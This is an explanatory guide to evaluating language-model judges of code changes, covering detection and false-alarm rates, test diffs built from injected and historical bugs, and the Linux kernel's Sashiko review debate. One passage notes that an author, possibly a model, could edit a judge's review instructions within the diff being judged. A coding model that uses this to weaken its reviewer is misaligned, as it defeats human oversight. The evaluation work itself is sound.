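# Choosing a model to judge other models' work: test diffs, pass bars and adversarial judging

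## What a model judge does and how its errors are counted

A model judge is a language model that checks another language model's output. Software teams use such judges to review code because coding agents now write changes faster than people can read them. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from GitHub showing that in 2025 the number of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) rose 23%, while the number of review comments rose 0.35%. In the paper's own sample of 518,000 merged pull requests that a bot had reviewed, more than half show no human activity after the bot's review.

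Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of ten items or more, and its team asks a coding agent to write the rule into the checkout program. The agent writes a condition that tests for more than ten, so customers who order exactly ten items lose their discount. The existing tests pass because they only try orders of five and twenty items. The agent, called the *author model*, submits a *diff*, which shows the lines added to and removed from the earlier version. A second model, the *judge*, reads the diff and gives a *verdict*, either passing it or objecting. A judge that objects usually lists *findings*, each describing one alleged fault. The verdict can be right even when no finding identifies the bug, as when the judge objects only because the new function does not check for negative quantities.

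*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 42 studies, gives a more general definition. A judge takes an item, some criteria, a type of evaluation (score one item, compare two, rank several) and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result and, optionally, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For the discount diff, the criterion is correctness, and there is no reference answer because the judge would be unnecessary if someone already had one.

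### Four jobs

The judge in the example might be *blocking a merge*, the step that makes a change part of the main code. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs such a judge on its own engineers' work, and Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives the rule for acting on its findings. The judge rates each finding "critical" if it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, "warning" if it is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and "suggestion" if it is an improvement worth considering. One critical finding blocks the merge. Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk cancel the judge's earlier approval. An otherwise clean change with a single warning goes through with a comment, and a human reviewer can force an approval by typing "break glass", whatever the judge found. Under this rule, the discount bug could well reach customers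 even after the judge found it, if the judge rated it a warning and the engineer ignored the comment.

*Commenting for a human reviewer* is a different job, and it is the default for Copilot, GitHub's assistant. Its reviews do not count toward the approvals that a team requires before a merge, as GitHub documents. Administrators can now change that. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview feature, off by default, that lets Copilot give approvals that do count, if need be only for chosen file paths. So one setting moves the same judge from the second job to the first. Cloudflare's reviewer does both at once. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, counts close to 230,000 violations that it flagged within a few months, of which almost 16,000, or about 7%, led it to withhold approval. (These were breaches of the company's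 engineering standards, not bugs.)

Researchers also use judges for *grading a benchmark*. Here the judge is given the reference answer and only decides whether a reviewer's comment describes the same fault. The last use is *scoring severity in a log of an agent's work*. The judge reads which commands the agent ran and which files it touched, and rates how serious each misstep was. A misstep need not be a bug, since an agent can delete a backup with code that works as intended.

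A judge can be good for one of these uses and poor for another, because the same error does more harm in some than in others. When a judge blocks merges, a missed bug may go straight into production, and a false alarm stops a colleague's work. When it only comments, a false alarm takes a minute to read, but if there are too many, people stop reading the comments. A benchmark grader can be too lenient and still be useful for ranking systems, as long as it is equally lenient to all of them.

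The clearest measured case is *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine review systems on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each with one known defect. It measured how often each system found the defect and what share of its comments were useful, whether about that defect or something else. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. It looks respectable as a commenter but would be close to worthless as the only check for bugs before code is merged. GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5.2 found about the same share of defects (33.7% and 33.0%) when each criticised and revised its own review, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 points lower. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and not gate merges.

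The grading in that experiment is an example of benchmark judging. Three models scored the same comments. For each of the nine systems, GPT-5.4 gave the highest usefulness score of the three and DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the lowest, but all three agreed on the direction of the differences between systems. That agreement is enough to rank the systems. A team deciding whether a particular reviewer's comments are worth its engineers' time also needs to know how high the score is, and that depended on which model did the grading.

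There are reasons besides accuracy to pick different judges for different jobs. Because of call volume and waiting time, *BuggyMLE* (2026), a test of agents that repair machine-learning code, uses Claude Opus 4.8 for one slow review of each repository (all of a project's code), Claude Haiku 5.5 to grade individual repairs and Gemini 3.8 Flash for checks during training.

### The candidate is a configuration

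A team that tests a judge is testing a model together with its prompt, its reasoning effort (how much computation it may spend before it answers), its access to the repository, and its tools. Changing any one of these changes the error rates, sometimes by more than changing the model would, so the test can't show which model makes the best judge.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested models on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories, each with a bug that people had confirmed. The best configuration, built on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings for 71.9% of the pull requests. Changing only the effort setting from low to maximum raised the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rate from around 36% to 57%, at about 23 times the cost. A report that "Luna finds 57% of bugs" would therefore mislead any team that planned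 to run it at low effort.

The prompt also matters, but more for some judges than others. Yang and colleagues replaced a prompt that asked only for important findings with one that asked for comprehensive ones. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about five points at roughly the same cost. Claude Opus 5 barely changed on bugs that people had caught before the merge and lost almost two points on bugs that they had caught later. A prompt tuned for last year's judge may therefore do nothing for its replacement. The harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools, also made a difference. Claude Opus 5 started an average of nine sub-agents per review in one harness and none in another, and the cost differed sharply. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could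 read the whole repository and run code.

Some parts of a judge's configuration are easy to overlook. GitHub says administrators can set a default effort level for Copilot's automatic reviews. A team that lowers it to save money is in effect using a judge it never tested. Copilot also reads a repository's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, according to GitHub. This lets engineers try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an author, human or model, change the judge's instructions in the same diff the judge is about to review.

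### Four outcomes, three rates

Suppose a team knows the truth about each diff in its test. Then every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Judge objects | Judge passes the diff |
|---|---|---|
| **Diff contains a bug** | bug caught | bug missed |
| **Diff is clean** | clean code accused | clean code passed |

The *detection rate*, which many papers call recall or sensitivity, comes from the top row. It is the number of bugs caught divided by the total number of bugs. The *false alarm rate* comes from the bottom row. It is the number of clean diffs the judge objects to divided by the total number of clean diffs. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge can get a detection rate of 100% by objecting to everything or a false alarm rate of zero by never objecting.

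*Precision* comes from the left-hand column. It is the share of the judge's findings that are real faults, so it indicates how likely a comment is to be worth an engineer's time. Strictly, it is a share of findings rather than diffs, since a judge may report five faults in one diff, two of them real. Zhang and colleagues also count individual findings. For each pull request, they compute the fraction of a tool's suggestions that match something the developer then fixed, and they average those fractions over all pull requests.

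Some tests can't supply all three numbers. Every pull request in the Pereira and Yang benchmarks contains a known bug, so they give a detection rate but no false alarm rate. To measure false alarms, a team needs diffs that it has good reason to think are clean.

Papers define "positive" and "negative" differently. Most work on bug-finding treats a bug as the positive case, so a false positive is correct code flagged as buggy. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) treats correct code as the positive case, so a false positive is a buggy program that the judge accepted. Under that definition, a 3% false positive rate means that the judge misses 3% of bugs, and it doesn't measure how often the judge rejects correct code. It is safer to check which definition a paper uses before comparing its error rates with those in other papers.

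### Why precision depends on how many diffs are buggy

Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% reviews 1,000 diffs, of which 100 contain a bug. It catches 90 of the bugs and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 900 clean diffs, which gives 90 false alarms. If each objection contains one finding, and that finding names the real bug where there is one, precision is 90 out of 180, or 50%. Half of the judge's objections are wrong even though it is right about 90% of the diffs.

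If the author model improves so that only 20 of the 1,000 diffs are buggy, the judge catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 clean diffs. Precision falls to 18 out of 116, about 16%, though the judge has not changed. The third row of the table below shows a test set in which half the diffs are buggy, a natural choice for a team that builds its own test cases.

| Buggy diffs in 1,000 | Bugs caught | Bugs missed | Clean diffs accused | Precision |
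|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

With *b* for the share of diffs that are buggy, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is

precision = *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

When bugs are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so a better detection rate hardly raises precision. At 20 buggy diffs in 1,000, a judge that caught every bug would still have a precision of only 17%. To get back to 50% at that base rate, the judge would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8%.

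A judge that scores 90% precision on a test set where half the diffs are buggy may have only 16% precision in daily use. Precision measured in a test doesn't carry over to daily work unless the mix of diffs is the same. The other two rates carry over better, and a team can put them into the formula with its own estimate of *b*, provided the bugs and clean code resemble those in the test. Often they don't. Yang and colleagues found that the same agents did much worse on two large proprietary repositories than on open-source ones, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the diff itself (22.8% against 46.1%).

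### Agreement beyond chance

Often there is no known bug to score against, only a second opinion, perhaps from an expert or another model. Base rates also distort the obvious measure, which is how often the two agree. If 100 of 1,000 diffs are buggy, the judge above agrees with the truth on 90 buggy diffs and 810 clean ones, or 90% of the total. A judge that passes every diff without reading it also scores 90%, because it is right about the 900 clean diffs.

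*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters actually reach, *p*ₒ, and sets it against *p*ₑ, the agreement they would reach by luck if each kept its usual share of objections but handed them out at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The working judge objects to 180 of the 1,000 diffs, and 100 of the 1,000 are actually buggy. By chance alone, the judge would correctly call a diff buggy in 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8% of cases and correctly call it clean in 0.82 × 0.90 = 73.8%, so *p*ₑ is 0.756. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756), or 0.59. For the judge that passes everything, *p*ₑ is 0.90 and kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Fleiss's kappa extends the same idea to more than two raters.

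Kappa still depends on the share of diffs that are buggy. The same judge would score 0.80 on the set where half the diffs are buggy and 0.24 on the set with 20 bugs, so comparing kappas from different collections of diffs is risky.

Zhang and colleagues had experts repeat 125 of their automated judge's decisions about whether a developer had acted on a suggestion. The experts and the judge agreed on 85.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.71. Solving the formula for *p*ₑ gives about 0.50, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the cases. The kappa is higher than the imaginary judge's, even though the raw agreement is below that judge's 90%.

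Kappa also gives some evidence that some judging tasks are harder than others. When Yang and colleagues compared their models with human annotators on samples of 40, kappa was 0.89 for deciding whether a finding matched the known bug and 0.64 for rating a bug's severity. This is only a hint about scoring agents' logs, because the samples were small and the bugs were in code. Merging the four severity levels into two, critical or high against medium or low, raised kappa to 0.90. So people and models mostly agreed on which bugs belonged in the upper half of the scale, and much of their disagreement was between critical and high, between medium and low, or both. Any disagreement over what counts as critical would matter for a rule like Cloudflare's, which blocks a merge on one critical finding but allows it with a single warning.

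## Building test diffs from injected bugs and from real ones

A team can know beforehand which diffs contain a bug if it puts bugs into working code or collects past changes to a project that later turned out to be faulty. Both methods produce *fixtures*, fixed test cases that each have a diff, some context and a recorded answer that the judge never sees.

### The parts of a fixture

A good fixture holds:

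- the code as it stood before the change, with as much of the repository as the judge will see in daily use
- the diff
- the task, in the words that the author model received
- the place of the bug and its effect on someone who uses the program
- a test that fails because of the bug
- a severity, with a reason
- a *clean twin*, which is the same change done correctly

The judge gets only the earlier code, the task and the buggy diff. In a separate run, the clean version of the diff replaces the buggy one.

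The discount bug makes a small example. Before the change, the checkout program only adds up prices:

```python
# checkout.py
def order_total(prices):
    """Return the total for an order, in pence."""
    return sum(prices)
```

The task is "Take 10% off orders of ten items or more, rounding down to a whole penny." The author model submits this diff:

```diff
 def order_total(prices):
     """Return the total for an order, in pence."""
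-    return sum(prices)
+    total = sum(prices)
+    if len(prices) > 10:
+        total = total * 90 // 100
+    return total
```

The clean twin is identical except that it has `>=` where the buggy diff has `>`. The hidden test orders ten items at 100 pence each:

```python
def test_discount_starts_at_ten_items():
    assert order_total([100] * 10) == 900
```

The buggy version returns 1,000 and fails. The clean twin returns 900 and passes. Both versions pass the shop's existing tests. Running the old tests and the new one on both versions takes seconds, and it confirms that the bug is real, that the twin doesn't have it, and that the existing tests would not have caught it. The rest of the hidden record is short:

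| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | `checkout.py`, the line that compares `len(prices)` with 10 |
| Effect | A customer who orders exactly ten items pays full price |
| Severity | Warning: some customers pay too much, but there is no outage and no security hole |

A few details can go wrong even in a fixture this small. Without the words about rounding, a judge could reasonably flag the handling of odd pennies in the clean twin, and the team would count that as a false alarm. A branch name like `discount-boundary-bug` would reveal the bug, as would keeping the hidden test in a folder the judge can read. The severity rating needs a stated reason because Yang and colleagues found that people and models agree less about severity than about whether a finding matches a known bug.

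The twin helps the team spot lucky verdicts. A judge that objects to the buggy diff only because the function accepts an empty order will also object to the twin, so the team can see that the boundary error didn't cause the objection.

Some bugs can't have a reliable failing test. A race condition, where the result depends on which of two processes runs first, may show up in one run out of a thousand. The label then depends on a written argument that the bug exists, and a second engineer should check that argument.

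This fixture is also very easy, because the rule and the line that breaks it are only a few lines apart. Almost any current judge will probably catch the bug, so the fixture is good for checking that the test program works but won't separate strong candidates. A harder version would keep the ten-item rule in a pricing document elsewhere in the repository, so the judge has to find it.

### Bugs that people insert

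OpenAI used most of these parts in a project with a different aim. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code that would help the human raters whose scores OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT. They had to tell good critiques from bad ones, but on ordinary answers, two raters who compared the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better. Raters agreed much more when the code contained a bug that someone had already described.

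So the team paid contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor explained the bug as if they had caught it in code review, then checked that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. Afterwards, the contractor ranked their own explanation alongside three model-written critiques, and separately rated whether each critique mentioned each inserted bug. Contractors tended to score their own explanations higher than independent raters did, which is a good reason to have someone other than the test diff's author do the scoring.

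The one-in-three rule mostly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it catches the bug three times running with probability *p*³, so the bug survives the check with probability 1 − *p*³. That is 87.5% for a bug the critic catches half the time, and still 27% for one it catches nine times out of ten. McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and the models.

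A team that copies this rule should not use one of its own candidates as the critic. That would remove the bugs the candidate reliably catches and keep the ones it sometimes misses, making the test harder for that candidate than for its rivals. A model that isn't a candidate makes a fairer filter, and several such models are fairer still. OpenAI's team replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so some of the bugs were hard for ChatGPT to catch and others were hard for an early CriticGPT.

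McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with natural ones, which came from a set of ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low for a clear fault. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. The difference in difficulty is not surprising, since a person had already caught every natural bug in the set. We can't learn much from either set about natural bugs that everyone misses.

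The difference between injected and real bugs also affected CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on tampered code. Its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on injected bugs than on real ones, and it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the injected bugs. A team that adjusts its judge's prompt to do well on injected bugs could get the same result on a smaller scale. McAleese and colleagues list the mismatch among the main limits of their work, and add that their code samples were short and never spanned several files.

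Inserting a bug can also leave traces. A contractor may write in a different style from ChatGPT or leave behind an unused variable, and a model could then spot the edit without understanding the bug. To test for this, McAleese and colleagues trained *discriminators*, models that read a piece of code and predict whether someone has tampered with it. Small discriminators struggled on an even mix of tampered and untampered code, so crude traces are unlikely. Larger ones did steadily better, but they could equally have been detecting fainter traces or the inserted bugs themselves, so the test doesn't rule out fainter traces.

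A team with forty fixtures can't train a discriminator, but it can run a cheap check instead. It runs both twins through the same code formatter, shows them to a small model without the task, and asks which one has been tampered with. Without the task, nothing in the discount example reveals whether `>` or `>=` is correct. If the small model still picks the buggy version far more than half the time on bugs of this kind, something in the text reveals which version was altered.

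### Bugs that a model inserts

OpenAI's data collection took several months and a pool of paid programmers. Most teams will have a model write the bugs instead. Qodo, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, did this at the scale of whole pull requests. In Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*, its research team sets out the procedure:

1. Choose open-source projects of the kind that companies run in production, in languages from Python and TypeScript to C and Rust.
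2. Have an agent extract each project's coding rules from its documentation and code, and have people check them.
3. Collect recently merged pull requests that touch at least three files and change between 50 and 15,000 lines. Drop any that the project reverted or fixed straight afterwards, and make sure that the rest follow the rules.
4. Have a language model rewrite each diff so that it breaks some of the rules but still works.
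5. Add one to three functional bugs to each, such as logic errors, race conditions or resource leaks.
6. Check every modified pull request twice, and add to the answer list any natural faults that turn up.

This gave 100 pull requests with 580 known issues. At three functional bugs per pull request, at most 300 of the 580 can be injected bugs in the ordinary sense. The other 280 or more are broken coding rules and any natural faults that the last step added. Behavioural tests can't catch a broken rule that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so those labels depend on the rule being clear and on the people who checked them. A team that mainly cares about bugs would want separate scores for bugs and broken rules.

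Nearly six issues per pull request is also far more than most reviewers see in daily work, which inflates measured precision. Qodo scored its tools only on pull requests with injected faults, so its results include no false alarm rate. The original pull requests could have supplied one, since each is a clean version of one that was tested.

Qodo's own reviewer came first of eight tools, with an F1 score of 60.1%. F1 is a kind of average of precision and detection rate that drops sharply when either is low. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, objects that one language model made up the bugs and another decided whether the tools had found them, with no evidence that the bugs resemble real ones in kind or subtlety. Jai also points out that Qodo published the tools' reviews but not the list of injected bugs, so nobody can repeat the scoring. This is the most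 serious objection, because without the list outsiders can't check the others. Jai writes for DeepSource, which also sells a code reviewer and has its own benchmark, a conflict of interest which Jai admits at the start of the article.

Whether model-written bugs resemble real ones depends a good deal on how the model produces them. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) examined DebugBench, an earlier collection generated with GPT-4. Of its 1,414 buggy Python programs, 832 did not parse, so any ordinary tool would reject them before a reviewer saw them. Some programs contained text that gave away the bug, such as the value "bug introduction" or a comment reading "Here is the bug".

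Szalontai and colleagues started their own collection, MegaBugFix, from human mistakes. They selected 10,310 pairs of programs from Project CodeNet, a public archive of programming-contest entries that records which ones were accepted. In each pair, the same person had submitted a correct program and a similar wrong one for the same problem. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model to take the correct program and write the diff that turns it into the wrong one. Models that had to write out the whole program often returned it unchanged, and asking for a diff largely solved that problem.

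They then ran the model ten times on each of 3,438 correct programs. They threw out duplicates, programs that would not parse, programs the model had changed too much, and programs that still passed all their tests. This left 12,629 of the 34,380 attempts, or about 37%. The test run is essential because without it some of the "bugs" would be harmless edits, and a judge that correctly passed them would lose points.

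MegaBugFix tests whether models can repair bugs rather than find them in review, but the same method would work for building test diffs. There is little evidence that its bugs are realistic. Small models trained on part of the collection got better at fixing bugs in two other benchmarks, which shows that training on the bugs is useful, but not that their mix matches the mistakes programmers or coding agents make at work. The programs are also tiny, with a median of 11 lines. Outside code review, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has also used injected failures to test judges.

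### Bugs from a project's own history

Real bugs, unlike injected ones, are certain to be realistic. The Linux kernel is an unusually good source of them because developers who fix a bug normally add a "Fixes:" tag naming the commit (a recorded change) that introduced it. Anyone can then show that commit to a judge as if it were new and see whether the judge finds the bug.

Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, tested Sashiko, a reviewer he and his colleagues built for kernel changes, in this way. Sashiko runs a model through a series of passes for logic, memory, locking, security and so on. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reported that with Gemini 3.1 Pro it found 53% of the bugs behind 1,000 recent issues with "Fixes:" tags. A couple of months earlier the figure was in the low thirties. He did not filter the issues, and many were build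 failures or performance problems that are hard or impossible to see by reading code, so he doubts that any reviewer could reach 100%.

Gushchin also points out that human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs. The project's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, goes further and suggests that the system is in some sense already above human level. The test can't support that claim, because a bug only gets a "Fixes:" tag if it made it into the kernel, so the human score on this set is zero by construction. The bugs that human reviewers did catch never entered the set, and Sashiko may have missed some of those. The 53% does show that Sashiko could find many bugs that the existing process had let through, which is probably what a maintainer most wants to know about an additional reviewer.

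If the test set keeps every escaped bug, the score estimates how many of them the judge would have stopped. Removing the bugs that nobody could see in the diff will raise the scores and give a better measure of how well each candidate reads code. Yang and colleagues found that fewer than half of the bugs were visible in the diff, even in open-source projects, so the two versions of a test could give very different scores.

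Test diffs can also come from security bugs. Jai explains that DeepSource's benchmark uses 165 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each with the code before and after the repair. Reverted changes are another possible source, and the benchmark DashBench uses them alongside benign changes.

Real bugs don't guarantee a trustworthy score, though. Greptile, another vendor, rebuilt 50 pull requests from bug fixes in five projects and reported that its tool found 82% of the bugs. Augment Code, a competitor, then ran its own evaluation on the same five projects, and Jai reports that Greptile's tool scored 45%. Augment had "expanded and corrected" the dataset, so some of the bugs were different. That and the change in scoring rules may explain part of the gap.

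### The argument over noise

The test with "Fixes:" tags leaves out Sashiko's other comments on those commits. Paf (2026) had praised the validation in *False positive identification rate*, and iabervon, a reader of the news site LWN, raised this point in reply. If a reviewer catches half the bugs, but its other comments lead developers to add twice as many as it catches, the code gets worse. A false alarm is only harmless if the developer recognises it as false. Paf thought the worry was overblown and had yet to see Sashiko insist on a bug that wasn't there.

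Kernel maintainers disagreed about this. A day after Sashiko was announced, Stoakes (2026), in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, welcomed the tool but found it much noisier than an older set of review prompts by Chris Mason that he had run through Claude. Gushchin (2026) replied that Mason had originally written those prompts to avoid false positives, even though this meant missing real issues. Gushchin had no hard figures on how many were missed.

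The argument became sharper when Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, announced that he would not accept a series of patches until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions. Stoakes (2026) objected strongly in *mm/huge_memory*, a thread on the developers' mailing list. Morton replied that he had searched for his own e-mails that mentioned Sashiko and checked how authors had responded. In 22 cases the author agreed that the patch needed changes, in two the author said that it didn't, and one was unclear. Another ten to fifteen had no reply yet. He called this a really high hit rate.

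Morton counted 22 successes in those 25 replies, or 88%. Stoakes counted ten unanswered e-mails as failures and got 22 out of 35, or about 63%. His main objection was that Morton counted a review as a success if at least one comment in it was right, even though a developer has to read and answer every comment. Stoakes estimated that around 50% of individual comments had some validity.

Counting by review and counting by comment can give results much further apart than that. Suppose there are ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews contain exactly one correct comment while the rest contain none. The hit rate is 60% by review but only 20% by comment (six out of thirty). A judge can also raise its per-review score just by writing more comments, since each one is another chance to be right. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT was likewise more likely to catch a given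 bug when it made more claims. Any fixture set should therefore record individual findings as well as verdicts.

Morton thought that even 50% was plenty, because the most important rule is not to add bugs. Stoakes and David Hildenbrand disagreed. By Stoakes's count, those two had approved more of the reviewed patches than anyone else over the previous year or so. Hildenbrand wrote that it was a pain to dig through the output for the useful parts, and especially annoying when a new version of a patch brought more wrong comments. Stoakes worried that newcomers would rewrite correct code in response to false complaints. Gushchin asked whether people wouldn't accept a system that found all bugs if 20% of its reports were false, and Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that.

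Some of the noise came from reports about older bugs rather than from wrong claims. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, sorted 466 findings from 204 memory-management reviews by subject. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% its interaction with existing code, and 9% bugs that were already in the code. These older bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. The analysis used text patterns to sort the findings and did not check whether any were correct. Still, the numbers help explain how two maintainers could have such different impressions, since most patch authors never received a report about someone else's bug and about a fifth received many.

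Later estimates don't agree either. Based on limited manual checks, the Linux Foundation puts the false positive rate well within 20% and calls most of those false positives a grey zone. In *Stop false review statements*, Kozlowski (May 2026) complained about how many false positives and misleading comments Sashiko produced, and objected to a bot signing patches as a reviewer. But in *Re: Stop false review statements*, Ts'o (2026) reported that developers of ext4, one of the kernel's file systems, were satisfied that the false positive rate was low enough. They had first let Sashiko send reviews only to patch authors and the maintainer, then asked for the reviews to go to their whole mailing list.

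I would not read the drop from 50% to 20% as an improvement in the tool. All of these estimates are personal impressions or small manual checks, from different parts of the kernel and different months of a fast-changing project. They also rest on different definitions of a false positive. Stoakes counts a true remark about an old bug, or a correct but trivial one, as noise, while the Linux Foundation may put it in the grey zone.

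### Comparing the sources

| | Inserted by people | Injected by a model | From a project's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Plausible, but the mix of errors differs from the natural one | Varies widely with the method | High, but only for bugs that someone later noticed |
| **Certainty of the label** | High, especially with a failing test | High with a failing test, lower for broken style rules | Good for the known bug; other bugs may be present |
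| **Difficulty** | Adjustable | Often too easy without filtering | Mixed; some bugs are invisible in the diff |
| **Presence in training data** | The original code may be there, but the bug is new | The original code may be there, but the bug is new | Code, bug and repair may all be there if the project is public |
| **Clean controls** | The untouched original | The untouched original | The change with the later repair applied |

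For most teams, the best source of real bugs is their own repository. The judge will review code from that repository, and if it is private, the models have probably not trained on it. But a small team may have only a dozen well-documented bugs, and perhaps none of the rare, severe kind it most wants to stop. Injected bugs can fill those gaps, as long as the team reports results for the two groups separately. If a candidate does well on injected bugs and badly on historical ones, the historical result deserves more trust.

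To build a clean twin for a historical bug, the team has to apply the repair to the original change and rerun the tests. It can't use the project's current code as the twin, because the repair often arrived months later, on top of many other changes. The team also has to cut off the repository's history at the date of the original change, because reviewers like Sashiko may pass related commits to the model. A commit message that explains the repair would give away the answer.

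### Why a change with no later fix may still be buggy

A failing test can prove that a diff contains a bug, but no number of passing tests can prove that a diff is clean. Instead, people usually treat a change as clean if it has been in the code for some time without being reverted or fixed. Such a change may still contain a bug that nobody has triggered yet. Someone may also have fixed the bug in a larger rewrite without mentioning it, or deleted the whole file before the bug did any harm.

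Qodo dropped pull requests that had a revert or a quick fix, but still looked for natural faults in the remaining ones at the end and added any it found to the answer list. Gushchin asked other developers for a vetted set of perfect commits for measuring false positives. Stoakes doubted that the kernel had any, and Gushchin agreed that this was why the job was so hard.

Asking a second person to review an answer helps less than it seems. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that one rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique marked them down that far only 6% of the time.

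Hidden bugs in the clean set do the most damage to the best judges. Let *g* be the share of supposedly clean diffs that in fact contain a bug, and assume that a judge finds those bugs as often as any others. With *d* for its detection rate and *f* for its true false alarm rate, the team will measure

measured false alarm rate = (1 − *g*)·*f* + *g*·*d*.

If *g* = 10%, a judge that finds 90% of bugs and has an actual false alarm rate of 5% will appear to have a rate of 13.5%. A weaker judge that finds 40% of bugs and has an actual rate of 8% will appear to have a rate of 11.2%. The better judge looks worse because the team counts some of the real bugs it finds as false alarms.

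Whenever a candidate objects to a clean fixture, an engineer should check the claim without knowing which candidate made it. If the bug is real, the fixture moves to the buggy set, or out of the test, for all candidates. This is slow at first, but the clean set improves with each judge the team tests. Clean twins need the same checks, because passing the test that exposes the original bug shows only that the twin lacks that bug. The team also needs a rule for correct reports of old bugs in the surrounding code, since the diff itself may be clean.

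### Why fixtures need replacing

Fixtures lose value over time, and the most familiar reason is *contamination*. Once a bug and its repair are on the public web, the next generation of models may train on them, and a judge can then recognise the bug from memory. Injected bugs give only partial protection. MegaBugFix takes its correct programs from public sources, including the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. A model that has memorised the correct solution to a HumanEval problem might notice that one line differs without working out what the line does. To avoid a similar problem in their own training experiment, Szalontai and colleagues removed every program that came from HumanEval before testing on a benchmark that uses the same problems.

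A team can check for contamination by comparing a candidate's detection rate on older bugs with its rate on bugs made public after its training cutoff. If the rate is much lower on the newer bugs, and people don't find them any harder, a likely explanation is that the older bugs were in the candidate's training data.

Keeping fixtures private slows this down, but it conflicts with Jai's demand that vendors publish their data so others can check it. OpenAI never released the CriticGPT dataset, which came from its production training data. Privacy has little downside for a team choosing a judge for itself, since it doesn't have to convince anyone outside. A vendor that wants people to believe its ranking has to publish something, and could publish each set of fixtures when it retires them.

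Private fixtures also become less useful over time. Each time an engineer changes the judge's prompt and reruns the test, the prompt fits those bugs a little better, even though no model has trained on them. Reserving some fixtures for the final decision helps. Models also improve until every candidate catches the same bugs, and a fixture that every candidate passes no longer helps to choose between them. The model that writes the code changes too. A new coding agent may never get a boundary wrong but may miss a requirement in a file it didn't open, and last year's fixtures will contain few bugs of that sort.

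New fixtures can come from bugs that the current judge misses in daily work. These are realistic and recent, but using only them would be unfair to the current judge because its own results would determine the selection, which is also why a candidate should not filter its own test. The set should also include bugs that people or other tests caught first, whether or not the judge found them. If the team replaces only part of the set at a time and runs the old and new judges on the same version, it can still tell whether a change in the score comes from the judge or from the fixtures.

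## Deciding whether a judge found the bug

A team that has recorded the bug in every fixture still needs a rule for deciding whether a judge's reply describes that bug. The table scores four possible replies to the discount diff, where the faulty line is `if len(prices) > 10`, under three rules. The verdict rule counts any objection as a hit, the location rule requires a finding that points to the faulty line, and the explanation rule requires a finding that describes the actual fault.

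| Reply | Verdict | Location | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: "`len(prices) > 10` leaves out orders of exactly ten items." | hit | hit | hit |
| Crash: "`len(prices) > 10` raises an error when the order is empty." | hit | hit | miss |
| Vague: "The discount logic may mishandle some edge cases." | hit | miss | miss |
| Rounding: "`total * 90 // 100` should round to the nearest penny." | hit | miss | miss |
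| **Detection rate over the four** | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The crash reply is false, because an empty list has a length of zero. The rounding reply objects to something the task asked for. The rate also depends on small details of the location rule. *iCodeReviewer* (2025), which describes a reviewer for security faults, accepts a location within one line of the recorded one. The rounding line comes directly after the comparison, so that tolerance would count the rounding reply as a hit and raise the rate to 75%.

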